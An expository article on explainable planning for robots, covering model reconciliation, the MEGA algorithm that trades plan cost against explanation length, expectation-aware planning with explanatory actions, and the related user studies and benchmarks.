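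A partial explanation may be all the person needs. The 2021 paper allows for people who don't plan perfectly by accepting any gap smaller than a threshold δ. If δ is 1.5, the commander will accept the detour after the first report. A planner could also deal with the remaining gap by changing its plan, which is how balanced plans combine explaining with changing the plan.

An explanation can be measured by how much it narrows the gap, but adding facts doesn't always narrow it. In Amy's case, the park initially looks 5 more expensive than the mall. If Monica mentions only the car and the weather, the difference rises to 8. Both facts are true, but together they aren't even a partial explanation, because they make the park look worse.

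### Choosing the order

A progressive explanation presents the facts in an order that makes them easier to follow. Zhang and Zakershahrak assume that a fact takes more effort to absorb if it greatly changes the person's idea of the best plan. They measure the change in the cost of the best plan after each fact, add up the changes and choose the order with the lowest total.

Suppose the cost of the trips falls only when Amy knows about both the car and the weather. If Monica mentions the car and the weather first and the holiday last, the cost of Amy's best plan goes from 5 to 1 and then up to 9, a total change of 12. If she starts with the holiday, it goes from 5 to 10 and then down to 9, a total change of 6. Amy learns the same facts in both cases, but in the second she doesn't get excited about a shopping trip she can't take.

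Zhang and Zakershahrak also suggest measuring how many actions change from one expected plan to the next, or squaring each change so that several small adjustments score better than one large one. Both measures are guesses about mental effort, and they leave testing with people to later work.

In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) instead learned the measure from people. They collected explanations that people had put in order and used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers preferences from choices, to estimate what made one order better than another. Changes to the expected plan were important in both a scavenger hunt and an escape room, which suggests that people revise the plan as they listen. The researchers report that progressive explanations improved task performance and reduced mental effort compared with two other methods.

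### Explaining during the task

The robot can also spread an explanation over the course of the task. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, give the example of a voice assistant helping a man get ready for work. The assistant waits until he is about to make coffee to tell him there are no coffee beans, and until he needs to call a taxi to tell him his car has broken down, rather than listing all of the morning's problems when he wakes up.

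The planner compares the robot's plan with the plan that the person currently expects. Just before the two diverge, the robot gives enough information to make the next part of its plan match. The paper describes three versions of this method:

- The **plan-prefix** version makes everything up to the current step match the person's expected plan. It also has to avoid later facts that would make earlier actions look wrong.
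- The **next-action** version considers only what the robot is about to do, and assumes that the person won't go back and question earlier actions.
- The **any-prefix** version recognises that the person may have several equally good plans in mind, and only requires the robot's actions so far to match one of them.

In the Rover tests, the plan-prefix version gave three to six facts in total, but fewer than two at a time on average. The next-action version needed seven or eight. In that version, each action makes sense when it happens, but the plan as a whole may not, since the person's expected plan could still differ from the robot's at the end.

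The researchers also tested the methods on 150 online participants, who supervised a simulated rover while solving puzzles. The instructions left out facts such as the rover's limited storage and the need to calibrate its camera. Participants judged whether each of 30 actions was questionable. Only two were, and the researchers had inserted those at random. Participants who received online explanations questioned about five actions on average, compared with 7.3 for those who received a complete explanation at the start. They also reported a lower workload.

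This benefit seems to have come from getting each fact when it became relevant. Splitting up the information was not enough. When the researchers divided the complete explanation at random and spread it evenly over the task, participants questioned 8.8 actions, significantly more than when they heard everything at once. The total amount of information doesn't explain the benefit either, since the plan-prefix group received six facts and the complete-explanation group received five. However, the analysis excluded 56 participants, including everyone who missed one of the two random actions, so the results may not apply to less attentive supervisors.

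### How far towards the robot's model?

Every change in a model reconciliation explanation has to agree with the robot's model, M^R. The robot can add a fact that M^R contains or correct a belief that M^R contradicts, but it can't invent an obstacle to justify a detour. Without this rule, the search could return false statements that make the plan look just as good. Even with the rule, an explanation may be false because M^R may be wrong.

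Each change an explanation makes brings the person's model one fact closer to the robot's, but it does not necessarily make the plan more explicable. When the Fetch robot reveals only that moving requires a lowered torso, the two models differ less than before, but the plan now looks impossible to the person.

A successful explanation can also leave most of the differences between the two models in place. In the Rover tests, the person's model still had eight or nine of its original ten errors after a minimally complete explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues compare this with school physics, which teaches Newton before relativity. The simpler account can be enough for the purpose.

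But the remaining errors in the person's model can matter when the robot's task changes. Suppose the Fetch robot has explained only that moving requires a tucked arm, and its next task is to finish with its arm tucked and its torso lowered. Tucking does both, so the robot needs only one action. The person still thinks tucking affects only the arm, so they will expect the robot to crouch as well.

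## How does one planner trade explicable behaviour against explanation?

In model reconciliation, the planner chooses the robot's plan before looking for an explanation, which can make the explanation longer than necessary. Suppose a northern and a southern detour around the debris are equally good for the robot, and the commander's map shows the northern one correctly but has two errors about the southern one. A planner that has already chosen the southern detour must correct both errors and report the debris. If it had considered explanations while choosing the plan, it would have taken the northern detour and reported only the debris. Choosing the plan first also prevents the planner from accepting a slightly worse plan because it is much easier to explain.

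Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati designed MEGA (Multi-model Explanation Generation Algorithm), which chooses the plan and the explanation together. They presented it in November 2017 in *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning*, revised the text in 2018, and published the final version in 2019 as *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning*.

### What MEGA minimises

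MEGA returns a plan π and an explanation E. The robot must be able to execute the plan, every fact in the explanation must agree with M^R, and the plan must be optimal in the person's updated model, M^R_h + E. Among all the pairs that meet these conditions, MEGA picks the one with the lowest value of

|E| + α · |C(π, M^R) − C*(M^R)|

Here |E| is the number of facts in the explanation. The rest of the formula is the plan's extra cost over the robot's lowest-cost plan, multiplied by a weight α. The result is a balanced plan.

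The planner counts only the cost above the minimum, because the robot could avoid that extra cost by explaining more. If every plan for a mission costs at least 4, those 4 units don't affect the choice.

In MEGA, 1/α is the most extra plan cost that the robot will accept to avoid explaining one fact. If α is 0.5, the robot will accept up to 2 extra units per fact, and if α is 0.1, it will accept up to 10. A low α therefore leads to higher-cost plans that need little explanation, while a high α leads to efficient plans that need more. Zhang and colleagues used the same letter for the weight on a plan's distance from what people expect, so a higher α makes the robot conform more in their formula but less in MEGA.

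The number of facts stands in for both how hard the explanation is for the robot to send and how hard it is for the person to understand. The designer sets α, but it can change. For example, a robot could raise it when its radio link improves. The 2019 paper suggests basing α on the people who will receive the explanations.

The plan must be optimal in the updated model, which is a strict condition. In the rescue example, the commander's old map shows the corridor as open, so clearing it looks wasteful. Once the robot has reported the debris, the detour is a better plan than clearing it. Clearing the corridor is therefore never optimal on the commander's map, and MEGA would take the detour and report the debris whatever the value of α. MEGA can trade explicability against explanation only when different explanations make different executable plans optimal.

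### How the search works

MEGA searches through versions of the person's model, as the earlier search for explanations did, but without a fixed plan to justify. It works as follows:

1. Start with the person's current model and an empty explanation.
2. Find the optimal plans in that model and keep those that the robot can execute. Take the one that is cheapest for the robot, calculate its value from the formula, and remember the best result so far.
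3. If one of these plans is also optimal in M^R, stop and return the best result.
4. Otherwise, create new models by changing one more fact to match M^R, and repeat from step 2, always trying models with fewer changes first.

The planner can stop at step 3 because no model it hasn't examined can lead to a better value. The extra cost at that step is zero, so the plan's value is just the number of facts in its explanation. Every unexamined model requires at least as many facts, and extra cost can't be negative.

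Neither the search order nor the stopping point depends on α, so the planner can search once, keep all the candidates, and rescore them whenever α changes.

If α is 0, MEGA minimises only the length of the explanation, so it returns a plan that needs the fewest facts explained. The papers call this the most explicable plan. When two plans have equally short explanations, MEGA doesn't favour the lower-cost one, so a tiny positive α makes more sense in practice.

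At the other end, setting α to the total number of differences between the two models gives the robot's optimal plan with its shortest explanation. No explanation can contain more facts than that, so avoiding an explanation is never worth even one unit of plan cost. This assumes that every worse plan costs at least 1 unit more than the best one. If the next-best plan costs only 0.1 more, α has to be ten times as high. More generally, according to the book by Sreedharan and colleagues, the robot will keep to an optimal plan if explaining every difference would cost no more than the gap in cost between its best and next-best plans.

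For an explicable planner, the most explicable plan is the one closest to what the person already expects. Every plan that MEGA returns is perfectly explicable once the person has heard the explanation, so "most explicable" here means the plan whose explanation needs the fewest facts.

### One fact or three

The researchers demonstrated MEGA on a Fetch robot in a search-and-reconnaissance task. The robot had to photograph a spot in a damaged building while a commander followed the mission on a map drawn before the disaster. Rubble blocked the passage the commander expected the robot to use, and a collapse had opened a new way through. The robot could also use a corridor if it first cleared some rubble, which took a lot of effort.

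| | Low α | High α |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot does | Clears the rubble and uses the corridor | Takes its optimal route through the new opening |
| What it reports | The expected passage is blocked | The expected passage is blocked, and two other stretches are now clear |
| Number of facts | 1 | 3 |

The high-α plan needs two more facts in its explanation than the low-α plan. The 2018 text doesn't give the cost of clearing the rubble. If clearing it made the mission cost 4 units more than the optimal route, the robot would switch plans at α = 0.5, where the extra cost counts for as much as the two extra facts.

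Both explanations include the blocked passage. The robot can't use that passage, and as long as the commander thinks it is open, any other route looks like a mistake. Every plan the robot can execute therefore needs an explanation, even when α is 0, at the explicable end of the scale. The earlier kind of explicable planner would have taken the closest route available without explaining it.

### A rover that has had an upgrade

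The trade-off is easier to see when the person has many wrong beliefs. The researchers adapted the Rover domain so that a recent update lets the rover carry rock and soil samples at the same time. It no longer has to empty its store before collecting another sample.

A Martian who has been watching the rover doesn't know about the update and thinks the rover is more constrained than it is. The Martian believes the rover must collect soil whenever it collects rock, and must send back soil and rock data from a location before it can take a picture there.

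Suppose that the rover has to photograph an object. Once it has reached a place with a good view, it only has to take the picture. The Martian expects it to do all of the following:

1. Collect soil.
2. Send the soil data.
3. Empty the store.
4. Collect rock.
5. Send the rock data.
6. Take the picture.

The rover can act as the Martian expects, which takes five unnecessary actions, or take the picture at once, which it can justify only by correcting six of the Martian's beliefs. The better choice depends on how impatient the Martian is and how burdensome the extra actions are.

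MEGA can also choose something in between, correcting a few beliefs and doing some of the unnecessary work. In the test problems, it chose the robot's optimal plan with a minimally complete explanation when α reached 1. At lower values, it explained less and chose plans that were further from optimal.

The researchers found the same pattern with a robot bartender. Onlookers think the robot needs a free hand to fill a glass or shake a drink, so they expect it to keep putting things down. In fact, it can hold a glass and the shaker throughout. At low values of α, the robot gives up some of this efficiency and has less to explain.

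### Where the behaviour changes

In the researchers' user study, which used search-and-reconnaissance maps, the robot's optimal plans needed an average of 2.5 facts of explanation and had an average cost of 5.5. Balanced plans averaged one fact and a cost of 8.5. Explicable plans needed no explanation, but their average cost was 16.

These averages can show how α works if we treat them as three options in a single problem. The extra costs are then 0, 3 and 10.5, and the formula gives these values:

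| Plan | Facts | Extra cost | Formula | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5α | **1.05** | 3.15 | 10.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 3 | 1 + 3α | 1.3 | **1.9** | 4 |
| Robot's optimal | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | **2.5** |

The lowest value in each column is in bold. The explicable plan is best until α reaches about 0.13, where it ties with the balanced plan (10.5α = 1 + 3α). The balanced plan is then best until α reaches 0.5, where it ties with the optimal plan (1 + 3α = 2.5). Above 0.5, the optimal plan is best.

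These limits follow from how much the plan's cost rises for each fact the robot avoids explaining. Moving from the optimal plan to the balanced plan removes 1.5 facts from the explanation and adds 3 units of cost, or 2 units per fact. Removing the last fact adds another 7.5 units. At α = 0.2, the robot accepts up to 5 extra units per fact, so it makes the first change but not the second.

This is only an illustration, because the averages come from 124 cases with optimal plans, 25 with balanced plans and 40 with explicable plans, and not every map had all three. On a particular map, the limits could be quite different, or there might be no balanced plan.

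Still, the example shows that the robot's behaviour jumps between a few plans, even though the designer can vary the weight α continuously. Raising α from 0.14 to 0.49 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the whole plan, cutting its cost by 3 and adding 1.5 facts to the explanation.

Few jumps are possible because the robot explains whole facts, and for each length of explanation MEGA can select only the lowest-cost plan. If the robot's optimal plan needs three facts, MEGA has at most four levels to choose from (zero, one, two or three facts), however finely the designer adjusts α. In the Fetch demonstration, explaining zero facts was impossible, which left at most three levels.

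The planner will never choose some compromises, whatever the value of α. Suppose the balanced plan cost 12 instead of 8.5. It would still cost less than the explicable plan and need less explanation than the optimal plan, but its value would be 1 + 6.5α. That is lower than the optimal plan's 2.5 only when α is below about 0.23, and lower than the explicable plan's 10.5α only when α is above 0.25, so one of the other two plans would always score better. A designer who wanted this compromise would have to specify it another way, for instance by limiting the explanation to one fact and then minimising the plan's cost.

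### Adding a third cost

MEGA never leaves the person puzzled, since it requires the plan to be optimal in the updated model. The book by Sreedharan and colleagues relaxes this requirement. It describes a more general objective with three costs:

α · C(π) + β · C(E) + γ · C_IE(π, M^R_h + E)

C(π) is the cost of the plan and C(E) is the cost of communicating the explanation. C_IE is a penalty for any inexplicability that remains after the explanation. The designer chooses the weights α, β and γ.

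The book describes two special cases. The first requires the remaining inexplicability to be zero, which gives the problem that MEGA addresses. The second also requires the plan to be optimal for the robot, so the planner only has to find the optimal plan that needs the least explanation.

An example from the book shows how the outcomes differ. A robot has to cross a damaged building, and the commander's map wrongly shows one blocked passage as open and one open passage as blocked. Both the robot and the commander know about a third passage, which the robot can use after clearing some rubble. Suppose communicating one fact costs 50, far more than an ordinary move.

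| What the designer requires | Route | Facts reported |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest total of the three costs | Through the rubble | 0 |
| A perfectly explicable plan | Through the rubble | 1 |
| A perfectly explicable plan that is optimal for the robot | The robot's best route | 2 |

The robot takes the same route in the first two cases. If it reports nothing, the commander will think it should have used a passage that is actually blocked. The route through the rubble is still a fairly good choice because it puzzles the commander less than the robot's best route, which uses a passage the commander thinks is impassable.

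Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019), in *Expectation-Aware Planning*, ran a similar test of a planner on the same kind of map. When each fact cost 1 to communicate and an ordinary move cost 10, the robot took its best route and reported both errors. When they raised the cost of a fact to 100, the robot took a longer route through a closed door and reported only one error. They then replaced the requirement that the plan be optimal in the commander's model with a penalty. The robot took the same route through the door but reported nothing, which left some of its behaviour inexplicable.

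### Do three costs still make a single line?

It is natural to imagine a line from explicable plans to fully explained ones when there are two costs, but harder when there are three. The rescue example is small enough to work out completely. Suppose again that the commander sees only the robot's position. Let each unit of plan cost count as 1, let b be the cost of reporting a fact, and let g be the penalty for each unit of inexplicability.

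| Option | Plan cost | Facts | Inexplicability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the detour and report the debris | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 + b |
| Take the detour and say nothing | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 + 2g |
| Clear the debris and use the corridor | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

If the penalty for reporting is low (b is below 3 and below 2g), the robot should take the detour and explain. If the penalty for puzzling the commander is low (g is below 1.5 and 2g is below b), it should take the detour and say nothing. If both penalties are high (b is above 3 and g is above 1.5), it should use the corridor.

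These three options can't be ordered along a line, because none of them lies between the other two. The robot can switch directly from any option to either of the others if the costs change in the right way. On a plane with axes b and g, the choices form three regions that meet where b is 3 and g is 1.5.

If the designer fixes one of the costs, the trade-off becomes a line again. If the robot must never puzzle the commander, only b matters, and the robot trades conforming against explaining, as MEGA does. If the robot can't communicate, only g matters, and the robot trades conforming against puzzling the commander, as an explicable planner does. If the corridor is impassable, the robot has to take the detour and chooses only whether to explain it. MEGA's spectrum from optimal to explicable plans is one of these lines, and it exists because MEGA sets the remaining inexplicability to zero.

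Sreedharan and colleagues show that a planner can replace the explicability term, the last in the three-part objective, with a measure of legibility or predictability. For legibility, the robot might announce its goal instead of taking a longer path that makes the goal obvious. For predictability, it might commit in advance to doing certain things in a certain order. Such a commitment tells the person about the robot's choice of plan but doesn't correct any mistaken belief about M^R.

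### How long it takes

Like the earlier search for explanations, MEGA takes longer as the number of differences between the two models grows. The 2019 paper and the 2018 text report the same times for three Rover problems and three bartender problems. The next table gives these times in seconds, with the number of facts explained in brackets.

| Problem | 2 differences | 7 differences | 10 differences |
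|---|---|---|---|
| Rover 1 | 1 (0) | 6 (1) | 144 (3) |
| Rover 2 | 2 (1) | 126 (5) | 1,062 (6) |
| Rover 3 | 8 (0) | 10 (2) | 53 (3) |
| Bartender 1 | 19 (2) | 164 (6) | 5,576 (6) |
| Bartender 2 | 2 (2) | 58 (4) | 953 (6) |
| Bartender 3 | 45 (2) | 4,184 (5) | 5,062 (6) |

Every problem with two differences took less than a minute, but the slowest with ten took more than an hour and a half. The times also vary a lot between problems with the same number of differences, probably partly because the explanations differ in length. With ten differences, a search that stops at three facts examines at most 176 models, while one that continues to six may examine 848. The two problems that needed three facts were the fastest.

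An hour and a half would be acceptable for a mission planned the day before. The 2019 paper points out that the robot does this work while planning, so a person doesn't have to wait for an explanation. But a robot that finds a blocked passage during a rescue has to plan again immediately, and ten differences is not many for a damaged building.

### What the search guarantees

The 2018 text claims that MEGA finds the smallest possible explanation for a given problem, not just for a given plan. It attributes this to how the search works. *Explicability versus Explanations in Human-Aware Planning* (2018), a short summary of the work, repeats the claim.

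The claim is correct only if the planner examines every optimal plan in each model, because a model often has several and the robot may be able to execute only some of them. The algorithm printed in 2018 considers just one per model.

Suppose the robot has reported a blocked corridor, and the commander's updated map shows two equally good routes, one up a staircase and one up a ramp. The robot can't climb stairs, but the commander doesn't know this. Taking the ramp is optimal on the commander's map, so the robot could do it without explaining anything else. But if the planner finds the staircase plan first, it rejects that plan because the robot can't execute it, and moves on to another model. It may then produce a longer explanation, in which the robot also reports that it can't climb stairs.

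Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati correct this in the full text of their 2019 paper, *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*. Their revised algorithm goes through all the optimal plans in each model and keeps the original guarantee. They thought it would take too much computation, so they implemented a faster version, MEGA-approx, which checks only the first optimal plan the planner finds. They acknowledge that MEGA-approx can miss balanced plans. It doesn't guarantee the smallest explanation, and setting α to 0 doesn't guarantee the most explicable plan.

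Later work by the same group is more direct about the algorithm's limits. *Expectation-Aware Planning* describes the algorithm the researchers actually studied as incomplete and "not guaranteed to produce the least expensive balanced plan". The book by Sreedharan and colleagues also notes that the explanation "may be larger than required".

The robot can still execute the plans that MEGA-approx returns, and they are still optimal in the person's model after the explanation. But the explanation may contain facts that the person didn't need, and the robot may choose a less efficient plan because the search missed a more efficient one. The times and explanation lengths in the last table come from MEGA-approx, so some of those explanations may be longer than necessary. Missing a plan can also change the value of α at which the robot's behaviour jumps.

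The complete version would be difficult to run because the planner would have to consider every optimal plan in each model it reached, and a model can have an enormous number of them. If a robot has ten errands and every order is equally good, it has more than 3.6 million optimal plans. *Expectation-Aware Planning* avoids searching through models by treating each fact the robot might report as an action it can include in its plan.

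## Can an action be part of the task and an explanation at once?

When a robot reports that a corridor is blocked, the report takes time and has an effect, just as moving or lifting does, but it changes the commander's beliefs rather than the building. Expectation-aware planning uses this similarity by giving the planner explanatory actions alongside the ordinary ones, so a single search decides where the robot goes, what it reports and when. *Planning with Explanatory Actions* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019), an early version of *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020), described the method.

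The plain-language summary *A unifying framework for expectation-aware AI planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a warehouse robot that takes a roundabout route because it can't use the shorter one. Its supervisor doesn't know this and finds the route confusing. Worse, the supervisor may already have made plans that depend on the robot taking the shorter route.

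### The planning problem

An expectation-aware planning problem consists of the robot's model M^R and the human's model of the robot M^R_h. It includes no plan, because finding one is part of the problem. A solution is a pair ⟨E, π⟩, where E is a set of updates to the human's model and π is a plan that meets two conditions:

- π reaches the goal in M^R, so the robot can execute it.
- π reaches the goal in M^R_h + E, so the human believes after the explanation that it will work.

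These conditions are weaker than explicability. In the rescue example, the robot could take the detour and report nothing, and the solution would be valid even though the commander, who knows that the detour leads to the destination, still thinks it is too long. *Planning with Explanatory Actions* therefore defines a complete solution, in which the plan is optimal in both M^R and M^R_h + E. A balanced plan has to be optimal only in M^R_h + E.

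### How explaining becomes an action

The method borrows from epistemic planning, in which actions can change what people know or believe. The general problem is undecidable: no algorithm can solve every case. This version is much easier because the human only watches, every action is visible, and the robot doesn't have to follow endless chains of beliefs about beliefs. The researchers could therefore "compile" it into an ordinary planning problem and use standard search methods.

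For each fact about the world, the compiled problem has a second fact that records whether the human believes it. The problem also has a switch for each part of the human's model that the robot could correct. Explanatory actions turn these switches on to add missing parts, or off to remove false ones.

Consider the action "move from p1 to p2". The robot can make this move only if it is at p1 and the path is clear. The human thinks the robot can drive through debris, so the human's version of the action doesn't require a clear path. In the compiled problem, the move has the following preconditions:

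- The robot is at p1 and the path is clear.
- The human believes that the robot is at p1.
- If the switch is on, the human believes that the path is clear.

The move takes the robot to p2 both in the world and in the human's beliefs. A partner action, "explain that moving requires a clear path", has no preconditions, and its only effect is to turn on the switch.

Turning on the switch never makes the move easier. It can even block the move, because a human who wrongly believes that debris covers the path will now think the robot can't go that way. The robot then also has to report that the path is clear. A planner that only had to find a valid plan would have no reason to explain that the robot needs a clear path. The explanation is useful for ruling out alternatives, such as a short route where the human sees debris and expects the robot to drive through it.

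### Checking that no other plan looks better

The compiled problem contains only plans that the robot can execute, so the plan the human expects may be missing. If reporting a fact in the rescue example has a cost of 1, the lowest-cost plan in the compiled problem is to take the detour and report nothing, at a cost of 4. On the commander's old map, driving straight down the corridor has a cost of 2, but the search excludes that plan because debris makes it impossible.

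To catch such cases, whenever the planner finds a candidate, it adds the candidate's explanations to the human's model and runs a second search for the lowest-cost plan in the updated model. The silent detour fails because the corridor has a lower cost on the commander's map. The detour with a report has a total cost of 5 and passes because the updated map shows that the corridor is blocked.

The planner stores the results so it never checks the same set of explanations twice. It also checks only versions of the human's model in which at least one of the robot's plans works. *Planning with Explanatory Actions* concludes that the method never needs more optimality tests than the earlier search through models.

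The new method also avoids the weakness that could make MEGA-approx miss the ramp in the staircase example. The compiled problem has no staircase plan, so the planner returns the ramp plan, and the second search confirms that the commander knows of no lower-cost plan.

### Choosing a route from P1 to P17

Sreedharan and colleagues demonstrated the planner on a search-and-rescue map where the robot has to travel from point P1 to point P17. The action costs are 10 for an ordinary move, 20 for going through a door, and 50 for clearing rubble. The commander's map has two errors. It shows a clear passage on the robot's best route as blocked, and it shows a blocked passage as clear.

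The robot's best route has a cost of 80, but the robot has to correct both errors to justify it. A route through a door has a cost of 100, but the robot has to correct only one error, by telling the commander that the passage they expected it to use is blocked. If each correction adds e, the total costs are 80 + 2e and 100 + e.

| Cost of one explanation | Best route, two facts | Door route, one fact |
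|---|---|---|
| 1 | **82** | 101 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 |
| 100 | 280 | **200** |

The planner switches routes when an explanation costs 20, because the second explanation then costs as much as the best route saves over the door route. The researchers tested costs of 1 and 100, which fall on either side of 20.

A theorem in *Planning with Explanatory Actions* guarantees that the robot will keep to its own best plan, with the shortest explanation, if all the possible explanations together cost no more than the optimality gap. This gap is the difference in cost between the robot's best and next-best plans. Every action cost on this map is a multiple of 10, so the gap is at least 10. With two possible explanations, the robot is certain to keep to its best route if each costs 5 or less. The bound is conservative, since the planner doesn't switch until each explanation costs 20.

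A designer may not know the gap, so the same text suggests using the difference between the two lowest action costs as a lower limit. But the gap can be smaller than that. If actions cost 5 and 7, the suggested limit is 2. One plan might use two actions that cost 7, for a total of 14, and another might use three that cost 5, for a total of 15, so the gap would be only 1. A designer who relied on the suggested limit could set the cost of explanations too high for the theorem to apply.

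### Leaving out the last explanation

When an explanation has a cost of 100, reporting the blocked passage adds as much to the plan's total cost as the whole journey does. The robot has to report it because the plan must be optimal on the commander's updated map. Soft explicability replaces that requirement with a penalty that increases as the plan looks more wasteful.

Suppose the route the commander originally expected costs 70 on the old map. This figure is made up, but it must be below 80, or the robot's best route would not need the second explanation. Suppose also that the penalty is 1 for each unit of cost that looks unnecessary.

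| Route | What the robot reports | Plan cost | Reporting cost | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Both errors | 80 | 200 | 0 | 280 |
| Best | Its own passage is clear | 80 | 100 | 10 | 190 |
| Door | The expected passage is blocked | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Door | Nothing | 100 | 0 | 30 | **130** |

The robot now goes through the door without reporting anything, and the commander thinks it has wasted 30 units. In the researchers' own test with a penalty, the planner made the same choice. If the penalty in this example rose above about 3.3 per unit, the robot would go back to reporting the blocked passage.

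The table leaves out taking the best route in silence because the commander thinks a passage on that route is blocked, so the plan would seem impossible. Soft explicability allows a plan that looks inefficient to the commander, but the plan must still be valid in the commander's updated model.

### When a task action carries information

The actions discussed so far either did part of the task or explained something, but one action can do both, because people learn from watching a robot work. If a robot opens a door, anyone watching can see that the door wasn't locked, and if it drives through a passage, that nothing blocks the way. These changes in what people believe are epistemic side effects, and the robot doesn't need to report what the action has already shown. In the compiled problem, the designer only has to add the new belief to the effects of the ordinary action.

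In the literature, a "self-explaining plan" is any plan that includes actions, such as reports, that make the rest of it understandable. *Planning with Explanatory Actions* reserves "genuinely self-explaining" for plans that can do this without separate communication. The summary by Sreedharan and colleagues draws the same distinction between "implicit" updates, which come from watching the robot's behaviour, and "explicit" ones, which come from communication.

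Demonstrations conflict with one of the compilation's rules, which lets the robot take an action only if the human believes the action is possible. If the human thinks a door is locked, the robot has to say that it is unlocked before opening it, and by then opening the door reveals nothing new. To allow the demonstration, the designer has to drop this rule for that action.

Doing so would change the result on the P1-to-P17 map. Suppose the commander is watching, and driving through the passage counts as showing that it is clear. The robot's best route then needs only one report, about the blocked passage, and costs 80 + e. The door route needs the same report and costs 100 + e. The best route costs 20 less whatever an explanation costs, so the robot no longer has a reason to use the door.

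The robot still has to report the other error because driving through one passage doesn't show that another is blocked. A demonstration also doesn't help someone who has to approve the plan before the robot starts. Even a commander who is watching may be puzzled while the robot heads towards a passage that looks impassable on the map.

### When to explain

An explanation is an action in the plan, so the robot can give it partway through the task. *Planning with Explanatory Actions* proposes that the robot must explain an action before performing it for the first time, and must correct a fact about the starting situation before any action uses that fact. The planner enforces this by marking each action and fact as unused at the start and removing the mark on first use, after which the explanation is no longer available.

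This rule makes the robot report the clear passage before driving through it. It doesn't affect when the robot reports the blocked passage, because no action in the plan uses that passage. The robot could drive past the turning that the commander expected it to take and report the blockage only at the end. Reporting the blockage earlier wouldn't change the plan's cost, and the plan passes the optimality test either way because the test considers all the explanations together. A designer who wants the commander to understand the route from the start needs another rule, such as requiring all explanations at the beginning.

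Treating explanations as actions also lets a robot plan for inattentive listeners. Earlier methods assume a person takes in everything the robot reports. The researchers suggest modeling explanatory actions with uncertain effects, as planners already do for physical actions that can fail, but leave this for future work.

### What the researchers proved

*Planning with Explanatory Actions* states that finding a valid solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, although solving them may take an extremely long time. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Ordinary planning is also PSPACE-complete.

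Any ordinary planning problem can be turned into an expectation-aware one, so expectation-aware planning is at least as hard as ordinary planning. The compilation turns an expectation-aware problem into another form of planning that is also PSPACE-hard. This shows that expectation-aware planning is no harder than ordinary planning as long as that other form is in PSPACE, which the short proof assumes.

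The plain-language summary contains a stronger claim, that planning with an observer's expectations is "theoretically no harder" than planning with a single model. The proof supports this for valid solutions but doesn't cover the requirement that the plan be optimal in the human's model. Problems in the same complexity class can also take very different amounts of time in practice, and this planner has to run a second search for every new set of explanations.

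The theorem about the shortest explanation also assumes that no action affects both the task and the human's model, so it doesn't apply to plans that use epistemic side effects.

### How fast it is

The researchers compared the compilation with the earlier search through models on problems from international planning competitions. In each of five domains, they created three versions of the human's model and paired each with five problems. They made ten random changes to each model, except in Gripper and Driverlog, where they made five. Every run had a 30-minute limit, and all explanations came at the start of the plan.

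The next table compares the basic compiled planner with the version of model search that considers the most relevant facts first. Times are averages in seconds, counting unsolved problems as 1,800.

| Domain | Compiled: solved | Compiled: time | Model search: solved | Model search: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 of 15 | 554 | 7 of 15 | 1,110 |
| Elevator | 15 of 15 | 51 | 3 of 15 | 1,610 |
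| Gripper | 5 of 15 | 1,293 | 6 of 15 | 1,243 |
| Driverlog | 3 of 15 | 1,558 | 3 of 15 | 1,507 |
| Satellite | 1 of 15 | 1,749 | 0 of 15 | 1,800 |

The compiled planner was far better in Elevator and clearly better in Blocksworld. It did slightly worse in Gripper and Driverlog, the two domains with only five changes to the model, though in Driverlog it solved the same number of problems and only took a little longer. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the compilation helps most when there are many possible explanations, because standard planning methods can then steer the search towards useful ones. Two domains are not enough to separate the effect of the number of changes from the effects of other differences between the tasks.

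They also tried penalising partial plans when the human would expect the rest of the task to have a very different cost. This cut the average time in Blocksworld to 440 seconds but made little difference elsewhere.

The two methods may have been solving slightly different problems. Each explanation cost twice as much as an ordinary action, so ten possible explanations cost as much as 20 actions, which is probably more than the optimality gap in most of the problems. The compiled planner could therefore choose a worse plan that needed less explanation, while the earlier method looked for an explanation of a fixed plan.

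Sreedharan and colleagues revised the benchmark in November 2019. The revised text still states a 30-minute limit but reports average times as high as 3,600 seconds. The figures in every domain except Gripper are consistent with a one-hour limit, so the revised times are not directly comparable with those in the table.

### Does the division between behaving and explaining survive?

In *Planning with mental models*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2024) use self-explaining plans to choose the best trade-off between explicability and explanation without searching through differences between models. They still call the two "competing characteristics of a plan". On the P1-to-P17 map, the two compete only when the robot has to communicate each fact separately. If driving through the passage also shows that it is clear, the robot can follow its most efficient route and correct one of the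 commander's errors without a separate message.

Actions with epistemic side effects are a problem for a single scale from explicable behaviour to explanation. MEGA's version of the scale adds the length of the explanation to the extra cost of the plan. An action with an epistemic side effect belongs in both parts of that sum, so the designer has to decide whether to count the fact it conveys as something the robot explained, even though communicating it added no cost.

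The reverse case is harder to classify. Suppose the robot drives up to the blocked passage so that the commander can see the obstruction, then turns back and takes its best route. If the detour takes one move each way, it adds 20 to the cost, whereas a report would add 100. The detour serves only to inform, but *Planning with Explanatory Actions* counts any action that changes the state of the task as part of the plan, and moving the robot does so. The whole journey therefore has a cost of 100 on the commander's updated map, where the best route has a cost of 80, so it fails the strict optimality test. A radio report of the same fact would pass, whatever its cost.

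So the method separates behaviour from communication by what an action changes, regardless of its purpose. This works for reports, which change only beliefs, but movement can also communicate. Sreedharan and colleagues cite earlier research in which robots' movements showed what they intended or were unable to do.

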